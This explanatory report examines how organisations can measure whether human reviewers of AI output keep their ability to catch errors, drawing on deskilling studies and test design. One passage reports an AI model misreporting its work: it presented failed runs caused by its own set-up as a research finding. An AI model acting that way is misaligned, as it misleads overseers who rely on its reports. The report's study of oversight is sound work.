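# Measuring whether human oversight capacity is being maintained over time

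## What oversight capacity is and how it can be lost unnoticed

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces and step in when it is wrong. Organisations rely on it wherever an AI's mistakes would have serious consequences. For example, a radiologist reviews an automated reading of a scan, or an engineer reviews code that a machine wrote. Oversight works only as long as these people can recognise errors, and working with the AI may weaken that ability. To find out whether this is happening, an organisation has to test the same skill repeatedly over years and distinguish changes in its people from changes in the test.

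*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. By its account, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. That is the right criterion, but a single organisation will struggle to measure it, because serious harms are rare and their number depends as much on the AI as on the people overseeing it. The paper also lists forms that effective oversight can take, which are taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, or working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Error detection is the easiest of these to test, because testers can establish beforehand which errors there are to find.

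A *reviewer* is a person whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output or decision is acceptable and to stop it if it is not. *Oversight capacity* is the ability of an organisation's reviewers to detect specified kinds of AI error, in time and without too many false alarms. The kinds of error must be specified because a team can be good at spotting insecure code and poor at spotting code that does the wrong job. Timing matters because an error found after release has already caused harm. False alarms matter because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but also blocks all acceptable work.

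A *case* is a piece of work that a reviewer must judge. A *hard case* is one that a competent reviewer can judge correctly but that a weakened or inattentive one is likely to get wrong. A case that everybody gets wrong does not count as hard in this sense because, like a case that everybody gets right, it cannot help detect a decline.

In an imaginary company, 24 reviewers check software changes written by an AI. About 1 change in 50 contains a serious error. Before a reviewer decides on a change, a second AI tool reads it and flags what looks faulty.

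### Headcount, time, ability and attention

Suppose a serious error gets past this company's reviewers. There may have been too few of them that week, or enough of them but with only four minutes each for a change that needed twenty. The reviewer may have had enough time but lacked the skill to see the fault. Or the reviewer may have had the time and the skill but, at the end of a long afternoon, approved the change without really reading it.

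Organisations tend to document the first of these and assume the rest. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that when companies need to show who oversees their AI, teams point to an organisational chart and treat it as enough, though it shows only that the people exist. Gaube and colleagues separate human factors (knowledge, skills, motivation, behaviour) from organisational ones such as available time and clear responsibilities. Measuring the human factors also requires separating what a reviewer can do under good conditions from what the same reviewer does on a given day. A formal test mostly shows the former, because people pay attention when they know they are being tested. Performance in ordinary work reflects all of these human and organisational factors together.

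The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Training can help reviewers who have lost a skill, but reviewers who have only four minutes for each review need more staff to share the work.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how operators lose skill when their work is automated. It is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. An operator who runs a plant by hand gets constant practice, but once the controls are automated, the operator watches and takes over only when something goes wrong. Physical skill deteriorates without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent months watching may control the plant like a beginner and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge deteriorates too, because people readily recall what they use often, and they build this kind of knowledge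 only by acting and seeing what follows. Bainbridge concluded that an operator who takes over needs to be more skilled than average, because by then the plant is already behaving abnormally and needs unusual actions.

The early automated plants gave little sign of trouble because former manual operators were monitoring them. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

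Only part of this carries over to a software reviewer, who stops practising writing code and finding faults that nothing has pointed out. The reviewer has no controls to lose the feel of, and reads code all day rather than watching dials that hardly move. If each reviewer at the example company handles 50 changes a week, each meets about one serious error a week. If the tool flags nine in ten of those, the reviewer meets an unflagged one only about five times a year. That gives the reviewer very little practice at finding unflagged errors, and they may never hear about the ones they missed.

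*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human direction. It argues that overseeing such systems itself makes people worse at oversight. People who approve one request after another stop looking closely at what they approve, and newcomers may never acquire the skills that experienced staff are losing. It is a position paper, and its evidence varies widely in strength, with developers' accounts of their own boredom among the weakest. Like Bainbridge's paper, it describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how fast ability is lost. Experiments and field data, such as the recent studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI, are needed to establish whether skilled professionals lose ability in this way, and how fast.

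### Why good results do not settle the question

A manager might reply that the numbers look fine. They may well look fine while reviewers get worse. Let the tool catch a share *a* of serious errors, and let the reviewers catch a share *h* of the errors that the tool misses. If reviewers act on every correct flag, the two together catch

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*.

With *a* at 0.90 and *h* at 0.60, the company stops 96% of serious errors. If a better version of the tool raises *a* to 0.95 while *h* falls to 0.30, the company stops 96.5%. The overall rate rises slightly even though the reviewers catch half as large a share of the errors left to them. That rate is also a poor guide to what would happen if the tool went offline or had the same blind spots as the AI that wrote the code.

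Counting the errors that reach customers does not show whether reviewers are getting worse at catching faulty changes, because the count also depends on how many faulty changes the coding AI produces. If 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty and reviewers stop 80% of them, 4 reach customers. If the AI then improves until only 10 in 1,000 are faulty, 4 still reach customers when reviewers stop just 60%.

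An organisation that wants to measure people's unaided ability has to test them without AI tools. Reviewers need this ability because they are paid to catch the AI's errors, and the tool doesn't help them with those even when it is running. Unaided skill may be unnecessary for some work where the tool is always on. The organisation also needs to test reviewers with the tool to find out how well the two perform together under normal conditions, since neither result can substitute for the other.

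Bainbridge raised a harder problem, which testing reviewers cannot solve. If an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate for the task, the human monitor cannot know which of the computer's decisions to accept. Errors that a competent reviewer could not catch fall outside oversight capacity, and a perfect test score does not protect against them.

### What European law requires

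The European Union's AI Act, cited here from the European Commission's online edition, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, override the output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine suggests. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them.

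Neither article contains a method for establishing that a person has this competence, or for checking whether they still have it two years later. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the AI system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months, but it has no similar requirement for the people who oversee the system. Six months would be too short a minimum for keeping reviewers' test results, because a company that tests its reviewers twice a year would have only one result on file.

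These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as ranking job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most systems already in use by then will fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

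The same regulation rewrote the Act's article on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Official guidance may still provide a method for checking oversight competence. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) describe guidance on deployers' obligations as still to come, and such guidelines are not binding. The example company, whose AI writes ordinary software, probably falls outside the high-risk class entirely, and its reasons for testing its reviewers are practical.

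### How much of the work AI now does

Leading AI laboratories are in much the same position as the example company, but on a far larger scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. The Next Web reports, in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, that Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024.

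AI is also taking on more research work. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. They point out that a person can do all this without understanding the result, and quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". A mistake that gets into a trained model may be undetectable afterwards, and removing it can mean retraining the model.

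Bodkin and colleagues also looked at code review in the public AI projects of 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period up to June 2026. Among changes with no detectable AI use, the share that a second person formally reviewed stayed at about 80%. But by June 2026, the number of comments reviewers wrote per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of its earlier level for these changes, and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use. Anyone who tracked only whether a review took place would have missed this decline.

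The figures do not show a loss of skill, though, because the same reviewing effort spread over more code would also produce fewer comments per line, and the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024. The data are about time and attention, and there is much less evidence about ability. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published assurance scheme for frontier AI that makes continued development depend on evidence that the responsible people understand what they are building.

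### How a steady score can mislead

To find out, the example company tests each of its 24 reviewers twice a year on 200 cases, 100 faulty and 100 sound. The test deliberately includes more faulty cases than ordinary work, where 200 changes would contain about four serious errors, too few to assess any reviewer. The sound cases expose reviewers who flag everything. They also let the company calculate sensitivity, which is how well a person tells faulty work from sound work, regardless of how readily they flag cases. Suppose the average reviewer catches 80 of the 100 faulty cases, and two years later the average is still 80, with no more false alarms than before. The company would like to conclude that no oversight capacity has been lost.

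The test cases may have become easier. If the company writes a new set each time, reviewers who score 80 on the latest set might have scored only 72 on the original. This can happen without any carelessness, because the coding AI's typical mistakes change from version to version and the people who compile the test draw on mistakes they have recently seen. Large testing programmes correct for such differences by equating, which means adjusting scores from different test versions so that the same score reflects the same ability.

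Using the same cases every time avoids that problem but lets reviewers answer from memory. For example, a reviewer who first caught 80 of 100 faulty cases might later recognise 20 of them and get those all right, but catch only 75% of the other 80, which is 60 cases. The score is still 80, although the reviewer's ability on unfamiliar work has dropped by five percentage points. Hearing colleagues discuss the test can have the same effect on someone who has never taken it.

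The people may also have changed. If six of the 24 reviewers left and their replacements average 92, while the 18 who stayed have slipped from 80 to 76, the team's average is still 80. That figure correctly describes the present team, and the company has as much oversight capacity as it had before. But the company is eroding the skills of the reviewers it keeps and making up the difference by hiring. The recruits learned elsewhere how to find faults, perhaps when programmers still wrote most code by hand, and the company is relying on their skills much as the first automated plants did. It can do so only while other employers still produce people with those skills.

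## Evidence on whether skills decline when AI does the work

There is some evidence, but not much, that working with AI weakens people's unaided ability. Within months of AI's introduction, Polish doctors working without it found fewer precancerous growths than they had before. A Norwegian trial found no such decline after doctors stopped using AI, though it could easily have missed a moderate one. Experiments lasting about an hour show that people learn less when an AI does a task for them, but this is different from losing a skill they already had.

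### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the video. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. Colonoscopy is a good place to look for skill loss because clinics already hold the data and because endoscopists, much like reviewers, have to spot things that are easily overlooked.

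*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool on some days and not others, and the main analysis covers only examinations without it. The doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in roughly the three months before the tool arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

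Expressing the same result as an odds ratio makes it easier to compare with other studies. Before the tool was introduced, 226 examinations found an adenoma and 569 did not, so the odds were 0.40. Afterwards the odds were 145 to 503, or 0.29. Dividing the second by the first gives an odds ratio of 0.73, and a ratio below 1 means a decline. The ratio is 0.70 (95% interval 0.55 to 0.90) after allowing for differences between endoscopists, and 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) after adjusting for patients' age, sex and reason for referral.

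Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill, and other things changed in those months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. A larger share of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. The adjusted figure accounts for sex and age, but not for information missing from the records, such as the reason for referral, which was unknown for 37% of patients.

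Doctors using AI in those same three months found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI. Earlier randomised trials had measured a gain of about eight percentage points from such tools. Either the doctors had lost so much skill that the tool could not make up for it, or the patients who came in those months had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues favour the first explanation, and suspect that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because their comparison groups had already lost skill. The second explanation seems at least as plausible. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% is not statistically significant, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

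Another objection is less convincing. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a genuine loss of skill is hard to square with two other measures, adenomas per examination and advanced adenomas, which did not fall significantly. But adenomas per examination did fall, from 0.54 to 0.43, by about the same proportion as the detection rate. Advanced adenomas stayed at 0.06 per examination, but there were only about 50 in the first period and 40 in the second, too few to reveal a moderate decline.

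In a letter to the same journal, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but question whether it is harmful. They write that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. They call this skill reallocation, and consider it unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also treats such before-and-after comparisons as signals that need confirmation.

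### Colonoscopy in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a larger trial, which followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. Each endoscopist worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 mm or more, because this measure does not depend on laboratory results.

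The six experienced endoscopists, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies beforehand, found such a polyp in 28.3% of examinations before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% after they stopped. The seven less experienced endoscopists found one in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Their improvement while using AI was statistically significant. After they stopped, their odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34).

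| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| When they worked unaided | On AI-free days, while using AI on other days | After giving up AI |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Later unaided rate | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval), not adjusted for patient differences | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

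The data do not rule out a loss of skill among the experienced Norwegian doctors. From a starting rate of 28.3%, the results are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% (an odds ratio of 0.76) to a rise to about 31% (an odds ratio of 1.12). The fall would mean that these doctors were missing nearly a fifth of what they used to find. If their true rate had dropped from 28% to 25%, a trial of this size would detect the drop only about one time in three, according to a rough calculation that ignores differences between doctors.

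The two studies do not clearly contradict each other either. Dividing the Polish odds ratio by the Norwegian one gives 0.75, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 1.03. That interval narrowly includes 1, so chance alone could explain the gap.

The Polish and Norwegian studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI in about half of their examinations when researchers measured their unaided performance. The Norwegians had gone back to unaided work, so every examination gave them practice. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone, but that would not help a company that keeps its tool running and needs its reviewers to cope when it fails. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the tool than without it. Doctors who never came to rely on a tool would lose little skill by using it, so these results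 may be weak evidence about people who do rely on one.

The less experienced group's last phase took place, on average, 17 months after their first, and trainees would normally improve over that time. Because the trial had no group of trainees who never used AI, it cannot show whether these doctors learned less than they otherwise would have.

Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after the AI was introduced. Endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas began to improve faster, while weaker ones kept learning at the same rate. An editorial on the study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. But doctors may improve for many reasons over three years, and ordinary learning could hide some loss caused by the AI.

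### Programmers learning a new library

The colonoscopy studies involve people who could already do the job, whereas *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied people learning something new. Its participants were 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find faults in code, read it, and understand the ideas behind Trio.

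*Is AI ruining our skills?*, a news article in *Nature* (Lenharo, 2026), reports that programmers who used AI in a study by Shen and Tamkin scored 50% on average, while those without it scored 67%. A difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in a hundred. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill that matters most to a reviewer, but Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, so this finding is weaker evidence than the overall result. They think the gap was widest there because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

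Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, and four who repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and dealt with errors themselves, averaged 65%, close to the average for the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the more capable or curious ones may have preferred to ask about concepts.

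In two pilot studies, Shen and Tamkin found it hard to keep participants from using AI in an unaided test. In the first, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

The experiment shows that people can produce working code without learning what they would have learned by writing it themselves. It doesn't show that programmers lose skills. The participants knew nothing about Trio beforehand, so they had no skill in it to lose, and the researchers tested them only on the same day.

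If experienced reviewers are losing a skill, their own scores will fall over time. Newcomers who are failing to acquire it may never show a fall, because their scores were never high, so an organisation would need to check whether this year's recruits, after two years in the job, do worse than earlier recruits did at the same stage. The example company would miss this if it only compared each reviewer with their own past results. Experienced reviewers can also fail to acquire skills, since they too must learn new libraries and new kinds of error.

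### Ability and willingness to try

A lower score without AI may reflect less effort rather than lower ability. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to measure both. In their first experiment, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with an AI that would give them the answer and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for wrong answers, so the researchers took skipping as a sign of giving up.

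The AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the other group. But the comparison was not quite fair, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that check by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment, with 585 people in the final analysis, screened everyone with a short test beforehand. This time the AI group solved 71% and the other group 77%, so the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was no longer statistically significant.

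Even if the AI group would have solved every extra problem it skipped, that would account for only half of the remaining gap. But some people may have typed a careless answer instead of skipping. The group without AI had also just worked through eleven similar problems by hand, and this warm-up may have improved its results. The session took about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the difference lasted until the next day.

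Other experiments suggest that the harm is not inevitable. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available, then alone again. Their unaided performance improved substantially overall. Those who had asked the AI for help ended up slower, with 3.42 correct answers a minute against 3.86 for the others, but they may have been weaker to begin with. Performance with the AI also overstated how well its users did alone afterwards. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback designed to make them think about how they were using the AI scored close to, but no better than, a group without AI on a later unaided test, so the feedback seems to have prevented harm without adding any benefit.

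### Pilots and physician assistants

Aviation has a longer history of automation than medicine or programming, and its evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how prolonged use of automation affects pilots' manual flying. They tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at three levels of automation, as Flight Safety Foundation reports, and counted the tasks on which a pilot made a significant error in speed, altitude or course. Extensive use of automation was associated with weakness in some cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. According to *Use It or Lose It*, an article about the study by Werfelman (2015), other skills stayed relatively intact for a long time.

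Finding a fault in code is more like keeping track of an aircraft's position than handling its controls, so this result is worrying for reviewers. But the study included only 16 pilots and compared how they flew under different conditions. It did not test them before and after years of automated flying.

A larger study by Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, report that recent flight practice predicted the pilots' performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. If the same holds for reviewers, a company cannot assume that its most senior reviewers perform best. But the study was observational, and pilots who fly by hand more often may do so because they are good at it. That would produce the same pattern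 even if practice made no difference. Regulators nevertheless require pilots to have recent practice.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical knowledge decline*, tested more directly whether knowledge fades when people do not use it, though their study did not involve AI. They studied physician assistants, American clinicians who must pass one exam to qualify and another later to stay certified. They compared the results of both exams for 3,139 people who qualified in 2013 and took the second exam in 2019 and 2020. They divided medical knowledge into 14 body systems and labelled each by how often people in a given specialty use it. For a physician assistant in neurological surgery, for example, knowledge of the nervous system is "dominant", knowledge of the heart is "relevant", and knowledge of psychiatry is "distant".

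Among people who were initially proficient in a subject, about 23% were no longer proficient at the second test if they used the subject daily, compared with about 41% if it was distant from their work. The estimated odds of decline were more than twice as high for distant subjects (odds ratio 2.26, 1.84 to 2.78). People kept their proficiency no better in subjects they used occasionally than in those they hardly used at all. For reviewers, that would mean that encountering an unflagged error a few times a year is not enough to stay good at finding such errors.

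The study counted people as proficient if they scored in the top 60% at a given sitting, so it measured rank rather than knowledge. If everyone had forgotten half of what they knew about psychiatry, 60% of them would still have counted as proficient. In distant subjects, 23% of people rose into the proficient group and 23% fell out of it. In subjects people used daily, twice as many rose as fell. The study is therefore good evidence that regular use gives people an advantage over their peers, but weak evidence about how much knowledge anyone lost. It also has only two time points, so it cannot show whether any loss happens quickly or slowly.

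### Lost skill, low effort, different cases and the passage of time

Lost skill is only one possible cause when unaided performance falls, as it did in Poland. The doctors may have tried less hard. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that constant AI support can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which describes effort more than ability. The cases may also have changed, as they probably did when the Polish centres drew more patients from their waiting lists. Or performance may have changed for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a heavier workload or, for trainees, ordinary learning.

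Randomised experiments like those with the fraction problems address two of these explanations, because both groups face the same problems over the same period. However, they last only minutes, and the participants do simple tasks or learn new ones. The colonoscopy studies follow experienced professionals through months of real work, but they lack a comparison group that kept working without AI over the same period. An organisation could create such a group by introducing a tool to randomly chosen teams first. To separate effort from skill, it would also need to compare people's ordinary work with their results on a formal test.

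As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tracked the skills of people who review AI output over a period of years. The doctors, pilots and programmers in these studies did the work themselves with a machine's help, whereas a reviewer judges work the machine has already finished. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes the closest match, a four-week study by Rani and colleagues. Participants' accuracy on new items immediately after using AI declined from week to week, but the study had no comparison group without AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reports on AI users in three waves and concludes that their ability to verify answers is eroding, but its figures cover how confident people felt and how often they used AI, neither of which is a test of skill.

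Longer-term evidence comes from older technology. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Gan and Gan propose a study that would provide the missing long-term evidence for reviewers by linking records of manual checking to repeated tests of what people can detect.

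## Choosing hard cases and establishing the right answers

Nobody seems to have tracked, over several years, the skills of people who review AI, so an organisation that wants to check its own reviewers has to build a test itself. Most of the work is finding cases that a reviewer whose skills are declining would get wrong, and confirming the right answer to each.

### From a list of errors to a blueprint

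The test's builders first list the errors that reviewers must catch. Gan and Gan recommend specifying the class of error, when someone must detect it, and what information reviewers would still have if their usual checking tool failed. "Bugs" is too broad a class, so the example company might list code that lets one customer read another's data, and code that runs without errors but does something the customer didn't ask for.

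Some entries can come from past incidents and others from the AI's known failures. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a good candidate from the research group Epoch AI, which tried AI models on its own work. While running a pilot experiment, the model GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. Anyone who reviews AI-run research should be able to spot a fault in the set-up that looks like a result.

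The next step is a job analysis, a study of what the work requires. Someone watches and interviews reviewers, noting what material they have, how long they get, and what they can do when they find a fault. Gaube and colleagues' template for documenting oversight is a reasonable starting point because it covers the AI's failure modes as well as overseers' authority and time. In one of their examples, an AI tool looks for bleeding in head scans. The risks include unnecessary treatment as well as missed bleeds, so a test for the tool's overseers would need to include healthy scans too.

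One job title can cover several jobs. Gan and Gan point out that at academic conferences, reviewers write individual reports while area chairs reconcile them, and the two tasks may call for different abilities. A senior engineer who settles disputes between reviewers therefore needs different cases from the reviewers. The analysis should also describe what a good review requires, which may differ from what reviewers currently do. If reviewers have started to skim every change that the tool hasn't flagged, a test modelled on current practice would count skimming as good reviewing.

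The blueprint is the plan for how much of the test each type of error gets. Of its 100 faulty cases, the company might give 30 to security faults, 30 to code that does the wrong job, 20 to lost or corrupted data, and 20 to faults that appear only when two parts of the system interact. If shares followed frequency, a type that makes up 1% of errors would get only one case, even if one such error could ruin the company. Caddick, Fraundorf and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, recommend that tests for doctors concentrate on knowledge gaps that are likely to come up in practice and make a real difference to care.

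Some of the 100 sound cases should look odd but be correct, so that reviewers can't do well just by flagging anything unusual. Later versions of the test should follow the same blueprint. Otherwise, a change in the mix of errors could look like a change in the reviewers' ability.

### What makes a case hard

Some cases are hard because the error is subtle. For example, one wrong symbol might make a program lock an account after six failed logins instead of five. A reviewer may know everything needed to spot the error and still miss it, so such cases measure skill at finding faults.

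Other cases are hard because the material is unfamiliar. Caddick and colleagues explain that experience varies from doctor to doctor, and one who works in a specialised clinic may rarely see certain patients whom they still need to diagnose correctly. A reviewer who always handles payment code will have similar gaps. The test should include unfamiliar cases because, as Gan and Gan note, a checking tool may fail precisely when the work moves beyond what the tool covers. But a case that is hard for one reviewer can be routine for another, and it becomes easier for everyone once the company adopts the technology involved, so testers should record how much each reviewer has worked with the material.

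If experts disagree about a case, the company should drop it or add whatever would settle the argument, such as a written requirement. Suppose 60% of qualified engineers would call a change too complicated to maintain safely, and the test counts it as faulty. A reviewer as good as those engineers would match the test's answer only about 60% of the time, and a lower score might just mean a different taste in code. In the results, this case looks the same as a subtle one that 60% of people solve. The company can tell the two apart only if it has a record of how the experts reached their verdicts.

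Irrelevant details can also make a case hard. In an experiment that Caddick and colleagues describe, trainee family doctors practised reading heart tracings with short patient descriptions. When a later case shared an irrelevant detail with a practice case, such as the patient's job, they were more likely to repeat the earlier diagnosis, which was now wrong. Test writers should vary such details independently of the answer, so that they neither help nor mislead reviewers.

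### Where reference answers come from

Testers can spend two days establishing the answer to a case that a reviewer must judge in twenty minutes, which is why they can know the answers to hard cases at all. Mistakes in the reference answers partly hide a decline. If a share *w* of them is wrong at random, and a reviewer judges a share *s* of cases correctly, the recorded score is

*s*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *s*)*w*.

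With *w* at 10%, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 70% appears as a fall from 74% to 66%.

**Expert panels.** Several experts judge each case separately, without seeing one another's verdicts or the AI's. If each of three experts is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time. On a harder case, where each is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time, and even a unanimous verdict is wrong 23% of the time. These figures assume that the experts' mistakes are unrelated. A panel whose members trained together, or rely on the same faulty documentation, will do worse. Keeping only unanimous cases tends to make the test easier than the job. If the panel works with AI every day, its members may be losing the same skills as the reviewers.

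Later outcomes can show that a change was faulty. If it brought down the service, it was faulty whatever a panel thinks of it. But outcomes arrive late, and nobody learns what a rejected change would have done. Many errors never come to light, as Caddick and colleagues say of medical diagnosis, so a year without trouble doesn't prove that a change was sound. Incidents also come only from errors that both the tool and the reviewers missed, so a test built entirely from incidents would make the team's overall ability look worse than it is.

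For software, formal checks include automated tests, mathematical proofs and working demonstrations of an attack. They are reliable for whatever they check, but code can pass every test and still do the wrong job if the code and the tests rest on the same misunderstanding. If a check is quick and inexpensive, the company should run it on all its work rather than have reviewers look for the same errors. The most useful checks for building a test of reviewers are those too slow or expensive for daily use.

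**Seeded errors** are faults that testers deliberately insert in verified work. The tester picks a type from the blueprint, inserts one fault, and confirms that it does the intended damage, for example by writing an automated test that fails only when the fault is present. A second person then looks for traces of the insertion, such as a comment that still describes the original code. The untouched original can serve as a sound case for other reviewers, which allows a close comparison because the two versions differ only in the fault. Gan and Gan trace the planting of faults in software testing to work from 1978. Organisations can also secretly insert seeded errors into live work.

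Seeded errors give the tester great control, but they test reviewers only on the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If every planted security fault is a missing permission check, reviewers could catch 95% of them and the company would still not know whether they would notice a password left in the code. People also tend to plant faults they already know how to find.

The company can roughly estimate how much its blueprint leaves out by comparing it with the serious errors that later turn up in live work. If 28 of 40 such errors fit a type on the blueprint, the test covers 70% of the errors the company has found and an unknown share of those it hasn't. The company can also run its coding AI on tasks with known solutions and collect the failed attempts. These contain mistakes nobody planned, along with the AI's own plausible explanations, but the company will collect only the failures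 its checks can recognise.

### AI as a judge of cases

Even the best AI models may not be good enough to supply the reference answers in place of experts, whose time is expensive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard for employees. A model may also miss the same faults as the AI that did the work, or favour work like its own. If the model marked faulty code as sound, a reviewer who caught the fault would be scored as raising a false alarm.

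*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models favour their own answers to medical questions. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, and each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared with and without a scoring guide, and telling the models who wrote each answer weakened it only slightly. The study compared the models' rankings with each other and not with doctors' rankings, so it measures how much models favour their own answers but not how often their judgements are wrong.

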